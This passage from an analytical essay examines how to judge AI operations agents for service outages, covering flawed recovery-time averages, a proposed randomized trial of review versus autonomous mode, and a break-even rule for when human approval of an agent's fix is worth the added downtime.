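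Nissist has grade E3 for its user study, and STRATUS has grade E1. The developers of STRATUS tested it on benchmarks. It is designed to undo any change that leaves the service worse off, but that guarantee holds only if the undo works perfectly and nothing else is changing the system at the same time. Neither system has a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

In the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only Narya reached E4. Narya is a Microsoft system without a language model that predicts which servers are likely to fail and takes preventive action from a short list. Its developers measured the results in production over 15 months, which they could do partly because the list is so short.

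Diviner appeared after the audit's search ended in August 2026. It would count as an investigator by these definitions. Its evidence would probably not meet E4, because Ghosh and colleagues didn't assign incidents to it in a controlled way or measure harm from wrong advice.

### How one outage changes the average

Even a careful before-and-after comparison can mislead if it relies on average recovery time. Suppose a team has nine outages of ten minutes and one of ten hours in one quarter. The average is 69 minutes, and the long outage accounts for 87% of the downtime. If the next quarter has ten outages of ten minutes, the average drops by 86%. A tool the team bought between the two quarters would seem to have caused the drop, even if it had no effect.

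In Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), Hochstein shows how easily this produces a false trend. He simulated a service with 25 incidents a month, drawing every duration from the same distribution, which had an average of 15 minutes and allowed for rare, very long outages. In the first year, the monthly average rose to about 12 minutes in month three, fell below five by month eight and rose sharply in month twelve. A vendor whose trial ran from month three to month eight could have reported cutting average recovery time by more than half, although nothing had changed. Hochstein believes, but doesn't prove, that real incidents follow a similar pattern.

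Davidovič ran simulations at Google using real incidents from three companies. He repeatedly drew two random sets of incidents from a company's records, shortened every incident in one set by 10%, as if a new product had worked perfectly, and compared the average durations. The results below come from Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, and the incident counts come from Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*.

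| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents on record | 798 | 350 | 2,186 |
| Incidents in 2019 | 173 | 103 | 609 |
| Simulations in which the average got worse | 38% | 40% | 20% |
| Simulations in which it improved by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

The imaginary product always worked, yet average recovery time got worse in more than a third of the simulations for Company A. Company C had the most incidents and the most reliable results, but its average still got worse in one simulation out of five. Davidovič also ran simulations in which nothing improved, and in many of them the average got much shorter or much longer.

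The claimed gains may still be real despite these results. A 52% reduction is easier to detect than a 10% one, and Meta had thousands of incidents. But the results make a claim like Traversal's hard to assess, because without the number of incidents nobody can tell whether a 40% drop is unusual.

An average over outages also differs from what customers experience, because more people run into a long outage than a short one. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, considers a service with a median outage of 30 minutes in which one outage in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. With the distribution he assumes, the average outage lasts just over an hour, but the average affected customer is caught in one that lasts about six hours. If *X* is the length of an outage and E means the average, a customer who arrives partway through waits

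E[*X*²] / (2 × E[*X*]),

or about three hours in this example. Squaring the lengths gives the long outages their weight. An agent that takes five minutes off every short outage might improve the company's average and do little for the typical affected customer.

### A better average with no better repairs

Average recovery time can also fall because the mix of incidents changes. Suppose a company's easy incidents take 10 minutes to fix and its hard ones take 100. If the company buys an agent that opens incidents for small faults nobody used to record, the share of easy incidents rises and the average falls, even if neither kind is fixed any faster.

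| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy incidents, 10 minutes each | 60 | 160 |
| Hard incidents, 100 minutes each | 40 | 40 |
| Total recorded time | 4,600 minutes | 5,600 minutes |
| Average | 46 minutes | 28 minutes |

The average falls by 39%, about as much as Traversal claims, even though neither kind of incident gets shorter. If the agent also slightly lengthened both kinds, to 11 minutes for easy incidents and 105 for hard ones, the average would still fall by 35%.

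Tickets left open can have a similar effect. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that the least serious incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services took the longest to mitigate because teams left them open. An agent that closed such tickets promptly would shorten the average recovery time without sparing customers much trouble.

Some ways of counting incidents make an agent look worse than it is. *FixItFlow* (2026), another study of Microsoft incidents, measures how long engineers take, so it reasonably counts only incidents at the two most serious levels and leaves out those that software mitigated automatically. If an agent fixed all 60 easy incidents in the example before anyone noticed, this method would count only the 40 hard ones, and the average recovery time would rise from 46 minutes to 100.

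Comparing incidents handled with and without an agent can also be biased, because engineers may give the agent the easy ones. Zhao and colleagues want researchers to report both how many incidents an agent could have attempted and how many it did attempt. Restoring service in nine out of ten attempts is less impressive if the agent attempted only ten of 200 incidents.

A company can also change how it measures recovery time after it buys an agent. *What does good incident management look like?* warns that definitions of "fixed" and "resolved" vary even within one company. Suppose a fault begins at 3:00, an alert fires at 3:10, service is restored at 3:40, and an engineer closes the incident at 4:30. The outage lasted 40 minutes from the fault to restored service, 30 from the alert to restored service, and 80 from the alert to the closed incident. If the company used the 80-minute measure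 before it bought the agent and the 30-minute measure afterwards, it could report a 63% improvement for an identical outage.

### Outages that never happened

Better averages still wouldn't settle the argument about approval, because incident records show the delays it causes more clearly than the outages it prevents. If a reviewer takes eight minutes to approve a good fix, that delay appears in the logs. But when a reviewer rejects a fix that would have taken down the whole service, the logs show only the rejection and perhaps a longer wait for recovery, because the larger outage never happened.

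Suppose a team's logs for a year show 200 approvals, with 1,600 minutes of waiting, and three rejections. The three rejected fixes might all have worked, and the reviewers prolonged the outages by wrongly rejecting them. Or one of the fixes might have deleted a database. A manager who looks only at the recorded minutes will conclude either way that approval wastes time.

Autonomous mode has the opposite problem, because teams can see the outages an agent causes but don't have a record of the minutes it saves by not waiting. They can estimate those minutes from how long approvals used to take, but they have no comparable record for estimating the harm that reviewers prevented.

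Engineers who want that record have to look for it. Nash recommends studying near misses and cites an example GitLab published in 2019. An engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect to another system. The team found that any interruption to the equivalent connections in production would have made the servers refuse all new connections. GitLab wrote this up as an outage that never happened, but most companies would probably not have recorded it, since no customer noticed anything.

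A team could do the same for rejected fixes by trying each one on a copy of the service. If the fix works there, the reviewer may have been too cautious. If it breaks the copy, that is some evidence that the rejection prevented harm. The copy won't match the live service exactly, and Ghosh and colleagues found that even a replay of saved data couldn't reproduce the permissions, timing and load of a real incident. Testing rejected fixes also misses the bad fixes that reviewers approved, though these usually show up as longer outages.

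### A trial of the two modes

A company could measure both the drawbacks and the benefits of approval by randomly assigning each incident to review mode or autonomous mode, with the same agent in both. The incidents in autonomous mode would show what happens when nobody can reject a fix, which records from review mode can't show.

The company would first list the eligible fixes, such as restarting one copy of a service or returning to the previous release. Each fix should be reversible, and the agent should already have spent some weeks proposing these fixes during live incidents without making changes. Zhao and colleagues also recommend starting with observation, then allowing a small number of limited, reversible actions.

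A trial could work like this:

1. An alert fires, the agent starts its investigation, and the paging software calls the on-call engineer.
2. The agent prepares a fix. If it is on the list, software picks a mode at random.
3. Depending on the mode, the fix waits for the engineer's decision or runs at once.
4. The company follows the service for a week, in case the fix causes trouble later.

When the engineer is paged in both modes, the modes differ only in whether the software waits for approval. A company that also wanted to know whether autonomous mode lets engineers sleep would need a third group, in which the software pages the engineer only if the fix fails.

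The main outcome should be the total time customers lose, counted from when the fix is ready and weighted by the share of customers affected. It should include any later outage that the fix caused. Engineers who don't know which mode handled the incident should decide whether the fix caused a later outage. The company should also report wrong fixes, fixes it had to undo, rejections, and median and 90th percentile recovery times, with separate results for day and night.

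Every incident should stay in the group the software assigned it to. If an approval request expires because the engineer slept through the page, the delay is a result of review mode, and dropping the incident would hide it. The report should also include incidents in which the agent found no fix or proposed one that wasn't on the list, so that readers can see how small a share of all outages the trial covers.

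The company could easily measure the wait directly from timestamps. Inferring it from average recovery times would be much harder. If outages varied as widely as in Brooker's example, the company would need about 4,900 incidents in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-minute difference.

Measuring whether review reduces rare, serious harm requires a large trial. Suppose 2% of fixes do serious damage in autonomous mode and review halves that to 1%. A trial would need about 2,300 incidents in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somarouthu's team at Amazon, with 250 investigations a month, would need more than 18 months even if every investigation ended in an eligible fix. Microsoft already has both modes, and its 35,000 incidents would have been enough if one in seven had involved an eligible fix.

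The company should also decide beforehand how much harm would end the trial early. If the agent's model changes during the trial, both modes should switch to the new one on the same day. Reviewers may read more carefully because they know someone is studying them, which would make approval look safer than it normally is. A long trial would reduce that effect as reviewers returned to their usual habits.

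The result would apply only to the fixes on the list, such as restarts. The trial could not show whether deleting a database needs approval, because no company should decide at random whether an agent may do that without asking.

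## When waiting for approval is worth the downtime

Few companies will run such a trial, but every team that uses an operations agent has to decide which fixes need approval. The team can decide with rough estimates of four numbers and some arithmetic.

### The break-even rule

Delay and damage need a common unit. Let an *outage-minute* be one minute with the whole service down, with partial outages counting in proportion. The four numbers are:

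- *W*, the outage-minutes that waiting for approval adds (the whole wait here, not just the time to log in)
- *q*, the chance that the proposed fix is wrong
- *d*, the reviewer's catch rate
- *H*, the average harm from a wrong fix, in outage-minutes, compared with stopping it

Suppose an agent proposes 100 fixes and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of wrong fixes stops eight of them. If waiting for approval adds six minutes of downtime per fix, it adds 600 minutes in total and prevents 8 × *H* minutes, where *H* is the average downtime in minutes that a wrong fix causes. Waiting reduces total downtime if *H* is more than 75.

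For a single proposal, waiting pays when

*q* × *d* × *H* > *W*,

so the break-even harm is *W* / (*q* × *d*).

Factories have used similar reasoning for decades. The statistician W. E. Deming divided the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a defective one through. If the share of defective parts is higher than that ratio, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is lower, the factory should inspect none. Deming considered inspecting a sample of each batch a waste of money, according to Michel Baudin's blog (2017). His rule assumes that the share of defects doesn't suddenly change. Papadakis (1985) worked through several manufacturing cases in which following the rule had saved money. Deming hoped that factories would improve until they could stop inspecting, but in several of these cases they never could.

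### By day, at night, and fully awake

This example uses illustrative numbers and assumes that one fix in ten is wrong. By day, approval takes six minutes and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong fixes. At night, it takes 20 minutes and the reviewer catches 40%. If the team waits for the night-time engineer to wake up fully, approval takes 40 minutes and the catch rate returns to 80%. The last two columns show the average gain per proposal, in outage-minutes, compared with letting the agent act at once.

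| Arrangement | *W* | *d* | Break-even harm | Gain if *H* = 100 | Gain if *H* = 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 6 | 0.8 | 75 | 2 | 109 |
| At night, deciding at once | 20 | 0.4 | 500 | −16 | 38 |
| At night, after waking fully | 40 | 0.8 | 500 | −32 | 75 |

The two night-time arrangements both break even when a wrong fix would add 500 minutes of outage, because the longer one doubles both the wait and the catch rate. The longer one loses more time than the quick one below that point and saves more above it, so the engineer should take the 40 minutes when a wrong fix would add a full day of outage (1,440 minutes).

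The 40% catch rate is a guess, because nobody has measured the rate for an engineer who has just woken up. It is close to the rate for hurried puzzle solvers. The 20-minute wait is twice the earlier estimate for a night-time approval, to allow for someone missing the first page. With a ten-minute wait, the night-time break-even would fall to 250.

Waiting for approval is easier to justify in a partial outage. If the fault affects a fifth of users, a six-minute wait adds 1.2 outage-minutes, and the daytime break-even drops to 15.

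### Good fixes that reviewers refuse

Reviewers also turn down fixes that would have worked. Let *r* be the chance that a reviewer refuses a correct fix and *L* the outage-minutes that each such refusal adds. Waiting then pays only when

*q* × *d* × *H* > *W* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × *L*.

If a daytime reviewer refuses one correct fix in 20 and each refusal adds 30 minutes, mistaken refusals add an average of 1.35 minutes per proposal. That raises the daytime break-even from 75 minutes to 92. At night, if a groggy reviewer refuses one correct fix in ten, the break-even for a quick decision rises from 500 minutes to 568. If the engineer wakes fully first and refuses only one in 20, the break-even is 517 minutes, so mistaken refusals slightly favour the longer wait.

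A reviewer who rejects every fix based on a faulty diagnosis would reject some that work. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that Cognition's 17-fault test is named after, had agents diagnose and repair 90 kinds of staged failure. When agents named the wrong cause, they still ended the failure in 22% to 62% of runs. Sometimes they applied a familiar repair to a familiar symptom without understanding the cause, and sometimes they saw that the fault persisted and tried something else.

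### A restart, a rollback and a database change

Sorting actions by harm is easier than estimating harm exactly. With the same illustrative waits and catch rates:

| Action | Assumed harm if wrong | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one of four copies that hold no information | 5 | Act at once | Act at once |
| Return to the previous release, same data format | 30 | Act at once | Act at once |
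| Return to the previous release after the data format changed | 300 | Wait | Act at once, or find a better reviewer |
| Switch a live database to another site | 1,440 | Wait | Wait until fully awake |

A mistaken restart takes down a quarter of the service for a minute and wastes a few more minutes before the agent sees that it didn't help. Reviewing restarts during the day prevents 0.4 outage-minutes on average but adds six. A team can write a standing approval for this kind of action.

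The risk of a rollback depends on whether the old release can still read the current data. If it can, a wrong rollback loses little more than the time needed to reverse it. But if the newer release has changed how the service stores its data, the old one may crash or write damaged records. An agent can check for such a change before deciding whether to ask for approval.

The result in the 300-minute row is uncomfortable. The action is worth holding for review by day, but at night it falls below the break-even of 500, even though it is no safer then. The rule favours acting at once at night only because the reviewer is slow then and misses so much.

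The database row has a real example, though the automation was ordinary software. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how maintenance work disconnected the company's main East Coast data centre from its network hub for 43 seconds. Database management software responded by making West Coast servers the primary ones. These began accepting new changes while the East Coast servers still held a few seconds of changes they hadn't copied across, so engineers could no longer switch back safely. GitHub's service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes (1,451 minutes), but parts of it kept working, so the total in outage-minutes would be lower.

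Any approval step would have prevented this, even with a tired reviewer. The network recovered before an engineer could have responded, so there would have been nothing left to approve. GitHub chose a simpler protection and set the software never to move a primary database between regions.

### When the catch rate is close to zero

Suppose the wait for approval is ten minutes and one fix in ten is wrong. If reviewers catch 40% of the wrong fixes, waiting breaks even when a wrong fix would do harm equal to 250 minutes of outage. That threshold rises to 1,000 minutes if they catch 10%, and to 10,000 minutes, or about a week, if they catch 1%. If they catch none, waiting only adds downtime, which would total more than 33 hours a year for a team with 200 approvals.

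*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar result for a junior agent that can pass its work to a senior one. Escalating is worthwhile when the gap in reliability between the two, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the loss from escalating. If the senior is no more reliable than the junior, escalating is never worthwhile, however serious the error would be.

Opponents of approval are right that the team should drop the step for restarts. For a database change, the team should keep the step but improve it by sending the request to someone awake or giving the reviewer better evidence. A holding action also greatly reduces the harm from waiting. If moving traffic restores 90% of the service, a 40-minute wait for an engineer to wake fully adds only four outage-minutes. With a catch rate of 80%, the break-even falls from 500 to 50.

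A team that can't repair the approval step can also keep the agent from making the change. The break-even rule leaves out this third choice because it compares only reviewed fixes with unreviewed ones. An unreviewed fix is worth running only if the time that correct fixes save exceeds the harm from wrong ones. Suppose a correct fix saves 60 minutes compared with leaving the repair to people. If one fix in ten is wrong, the average saving is 54 minutes and the average harm is a tenth of *H*, so people should do the repair themselves when *H* is above 540 outage-minutes.

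Agents can do worse than nothing. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of running applications while about 60 faults arrived over an hour. They measured how much user traffic failed or slowed down, compared with a run in which nobody intervened. With the model Kimi K2.5, four of the agent methods raised that amount to 124–150% of the no-action level. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four lowered it to 77–94%. The benchmark removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes even if no one had fixed it, which makes doing nothing look better. It also had about six faults active at a time, far more than in a normal hour.

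### A simulation in which asking was faster

One experiment seems to show that passing decisions to a person can shorten outages. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai and colleagues injected 1,664 faults into a 41-service ticket-booking system and collected 8,320 decisions. They ran every action in an isolated copy of the system, which they reset afterwards. Their policy learned from the decisions of a simulated operator that was deliberately imperfect. They repeated the test with five random seeds.

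| Method | Decisions passed to a person | Mean recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a risk check | 0% | 154 |
| Fixed playbook | 0% | 138 |
| Learned policy without a safety limit | 49.5% | 146 |
| The researchers' policy | 36.5% | 126 |

The policy that requested help in 36.5% of decisions recovered faster than the language model that never requested it. Recovery time here includes undoing failed fixes, so a method that makes fewer mistakes can spend some time waiting and still recover sooner.

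It is unclear how much waiting the test included, because the paper gives no unit for recovery time and doesn't explain how it counted the time people took. The unit is probably seconds, since the paper counts a fault as resolved if measurements recover within 60 seconds and describes one repair that took 52 seconds. If so, the escalated decisions averaged at most 5 minutes and 45 seconds (126 / 0.365), even if all the others took no time.

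That is optimistic for a night-time page. An extra 77 seconds of human time per escalated decision would erase the policy's lead over the language model, and 33 seconds would erase its lead over the playbook. Ten extra minutes would nearly triple the policy's average. The isolated copies also leave out lasting harm, which is the worst kind. The experiment therefore suggests that asking can be worth the delay when people answer within a minute or two, but it can't show that paging a sleeping engineer is.

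Recovery time also depended on which decisions were escalated. When the researchers adjusted five methods to escalate about 34% of decisions each, recovery times still ranged from 128 to 142. Their policy could also choose a gentler action. In one simulated network fault on a payment service, the playbook would have restarted a service that was holding unfinished transactions. The policy rejected the restart as too hard to undo and drained the service's connections instead, which ended the incident in 52 seconds without human involvement. Lowering *H* by choosing a gentler action can be better than either waiting or taking the risk.

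### Guessed inputs

Most teams will have to guess at least two of the four numbers. Suppose a team thinks its daytime wait is between 4 and 10 minutes, that 5% to 20% of fixes are wrong, and that reviewers catch 50% to 90% of those. The break-even harm could then be anywhere from 22 to 400 outage-minutes. Waiting is still worth it for the database change, whose harm of 1,440 outage-minutes is above that range, but not for the restart, whose harm of 5 is below it. A rollback that might do 300 outage-minutes of harm falls within the range, so better measurements would be useful there.

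The uncertainty is greater at night. If the wait is 10 to 40 minutes and the catch rate is 20% to 80%, the result ranges from 63 to 4,000, and the database change falls within that range.

A team that lets the agent estimate its own chance of being wrong risks relying on a biased estimate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a version of the rule that assumes the person is always right. Under this version, an agent should ask whenever its chance of being correct is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. They also prove that a consistent bias in the agent's estimate raises the expected cost. They tested eight language models on tasks such as loan approval and predicting hotel cancellations, and the models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

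The most confident model behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, while the models' real averages were between 75% and 80%. An agent that is wrong 22% of the time has a daytime break-even of 34 minutes. If it estimates its error rate at only 3%, it will calculate a break-even of 250 minutes and skip approval for everything between those two figures. These were fairly small or older models, and better ones may estimate their accuracy more closely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained one model to work through the arithmetic, and it chose correctly almost every time when given its accuracy rate. Without that rate it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The team should therefore supply *q* from its own records.

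Even good records go out of date. In Clark and colleagues' tests, the rate of successful repair varied from 40% to 79% between combinations of agent and model, so *q* on hard faults could be well above one in ten. Many of the failed repairs probably did nothing, which would lower the average harm. In Tian and colleagues' tests, methods that were harmful with one model were helpful with another. An agent whose vendor replaces its model every few months is unlikely to be a stable process in Deming's sense. A team that has stopped reviewing restarts can still have someone check a random one in ten afterwards. These checks don't prevent harm from the other nine, but they show whether *q* has changed.

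The wait also varies, because several agents may need the same person. If three requests arrive together and each takes three minutes to read, the last isn't answered for nine minutes. If the first two are for restarts and the third is for a database change, the restart requests delay the decision that most needs a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that can look for missing information themselves or ask one person who is only sometimes available. It proves that looking at each agent separately can't always give the best order for answering. In simulations, a method that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The model covers questions, not approvals, and assumes that the person always answers correctly.

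### Harm that changes while people wait

Some faults can make a service collapse and not recover by itself, so the rule is wrong to treat the sixth minute of waiting as no worse than the first. In one failure staged by Clark and colleagues, a hotel booking system had very short time limits and retried each failed request up to 30 times. Under heavy load, a brief strain on the processor made requests time out and retry all at once. The retries kept the system overloaded after the strain ended.

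Suppose there is a 10% chance that a six-minute wait lets a fault turn into a two-hour collapse. That adds an average of 12 minutes of downtime, so *W* rises from 6 to 18 minutes and the daytime break-even rises from 75 to 225.

The harm from a wrong fix can also grow if nobody notices it. GitHub's engineers needed about ten minutes to see that the databases were in an unexpected state, and longer to bring in the database team. By then the West Coast servers had taken in more than 30 minutes of new data. GitHub concluded that keeping this data safe required a slow rebuild. An agent's mistakes have longer to spread while everyone is asleep, so a team shouldn't assume that *H* is the same by day and at night.

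### Catastrophes that averages hide

A few disasters can account for most of the average harm from wrong fixes. Suppose 99 wrong fixes in 100 each cause five outage-minutes of harm and the other causes 10,000. The average is about 105, which is above the daytime break-even of 75, so waiting for approval is worth the downtime. But a team that has seen only 50 wrong fixes has a 60% chance of not having seen a disaster, in which case it would estimate the average harm at five outage-minutes and remove the approval step.

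A failure can also do serious damage without adding any outage-minutes. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital activated an old function in the system that sends orders to the stock market. The system stayed up. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes when it had only 212 to fill, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too (SiliconANGLE, 2013). People chose that rollback, so human control alone did not prevent the mistake.

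Teams can convert money or lost data into outage-minutes, but some losses are too severe to average against time saved. If a single mistake could bankrupt a firm, the minutes saved on other fixes would not make up for it. GitHub likewise chose protecting users' data over a faster recovery, pausing some features and accepting a longer outage.

The usual answer is to limit the risk of each action as well as the average. Dai and colleagues trained their policy to keep the overall rate of wrong fixes to 10%. It also rejected any action that could spread too far, was too hard to undo or had too uncertain an outcome, regardless of the average. The policy slightly missed the 10% target, with 11.2% wrong fixes, which is a reason not to rely on an average alone.

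### One mistake on many systems

The arithmetic so far treats each incident separately, but agents that share a model and instructions can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Ten services may each lose a quarter of their capacity on different days without causing an outage, but if they depend on one another and lose it in the same minute, they could all go down.

A person may have made the shared mistake. In the staged processor test, the agent took its 60-second limit for runaway programs from instructions that Samaddar had written, but another line of the same instructions gave 80 seconds. This did no harm on one test machine. If a company copied the instructions to 1,000 servers, agents could stop legitimate long-running scripts on all of them. Each approval request would look reasonable on its own, so 1,000 separate reviewers might all approve the same error.

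Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a system in Microsoft's Azure network that limits how often agents may act and how many devices they may change at once. The system sends any action that could affect too many services or customers to a person. If fixes for one type of incident fail too often, it automatically reduces the agent's autonomy for that type. A rise in failures across all types can restrict the whole system to giving advice. Malik reports that agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents alone and act needlessly in under 5% of cases, with no effect on customers, but gives no counts behind these figures.

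A good review is also more valuable when the same change will be repeated. If a person approves a change once and an agent then applies it to 100 services, one six-minute wait protects all of them. The daytime break-even falls from 75 outage-minutes to 45 seconds per service, provided the other services stay up while they wait for the decision.
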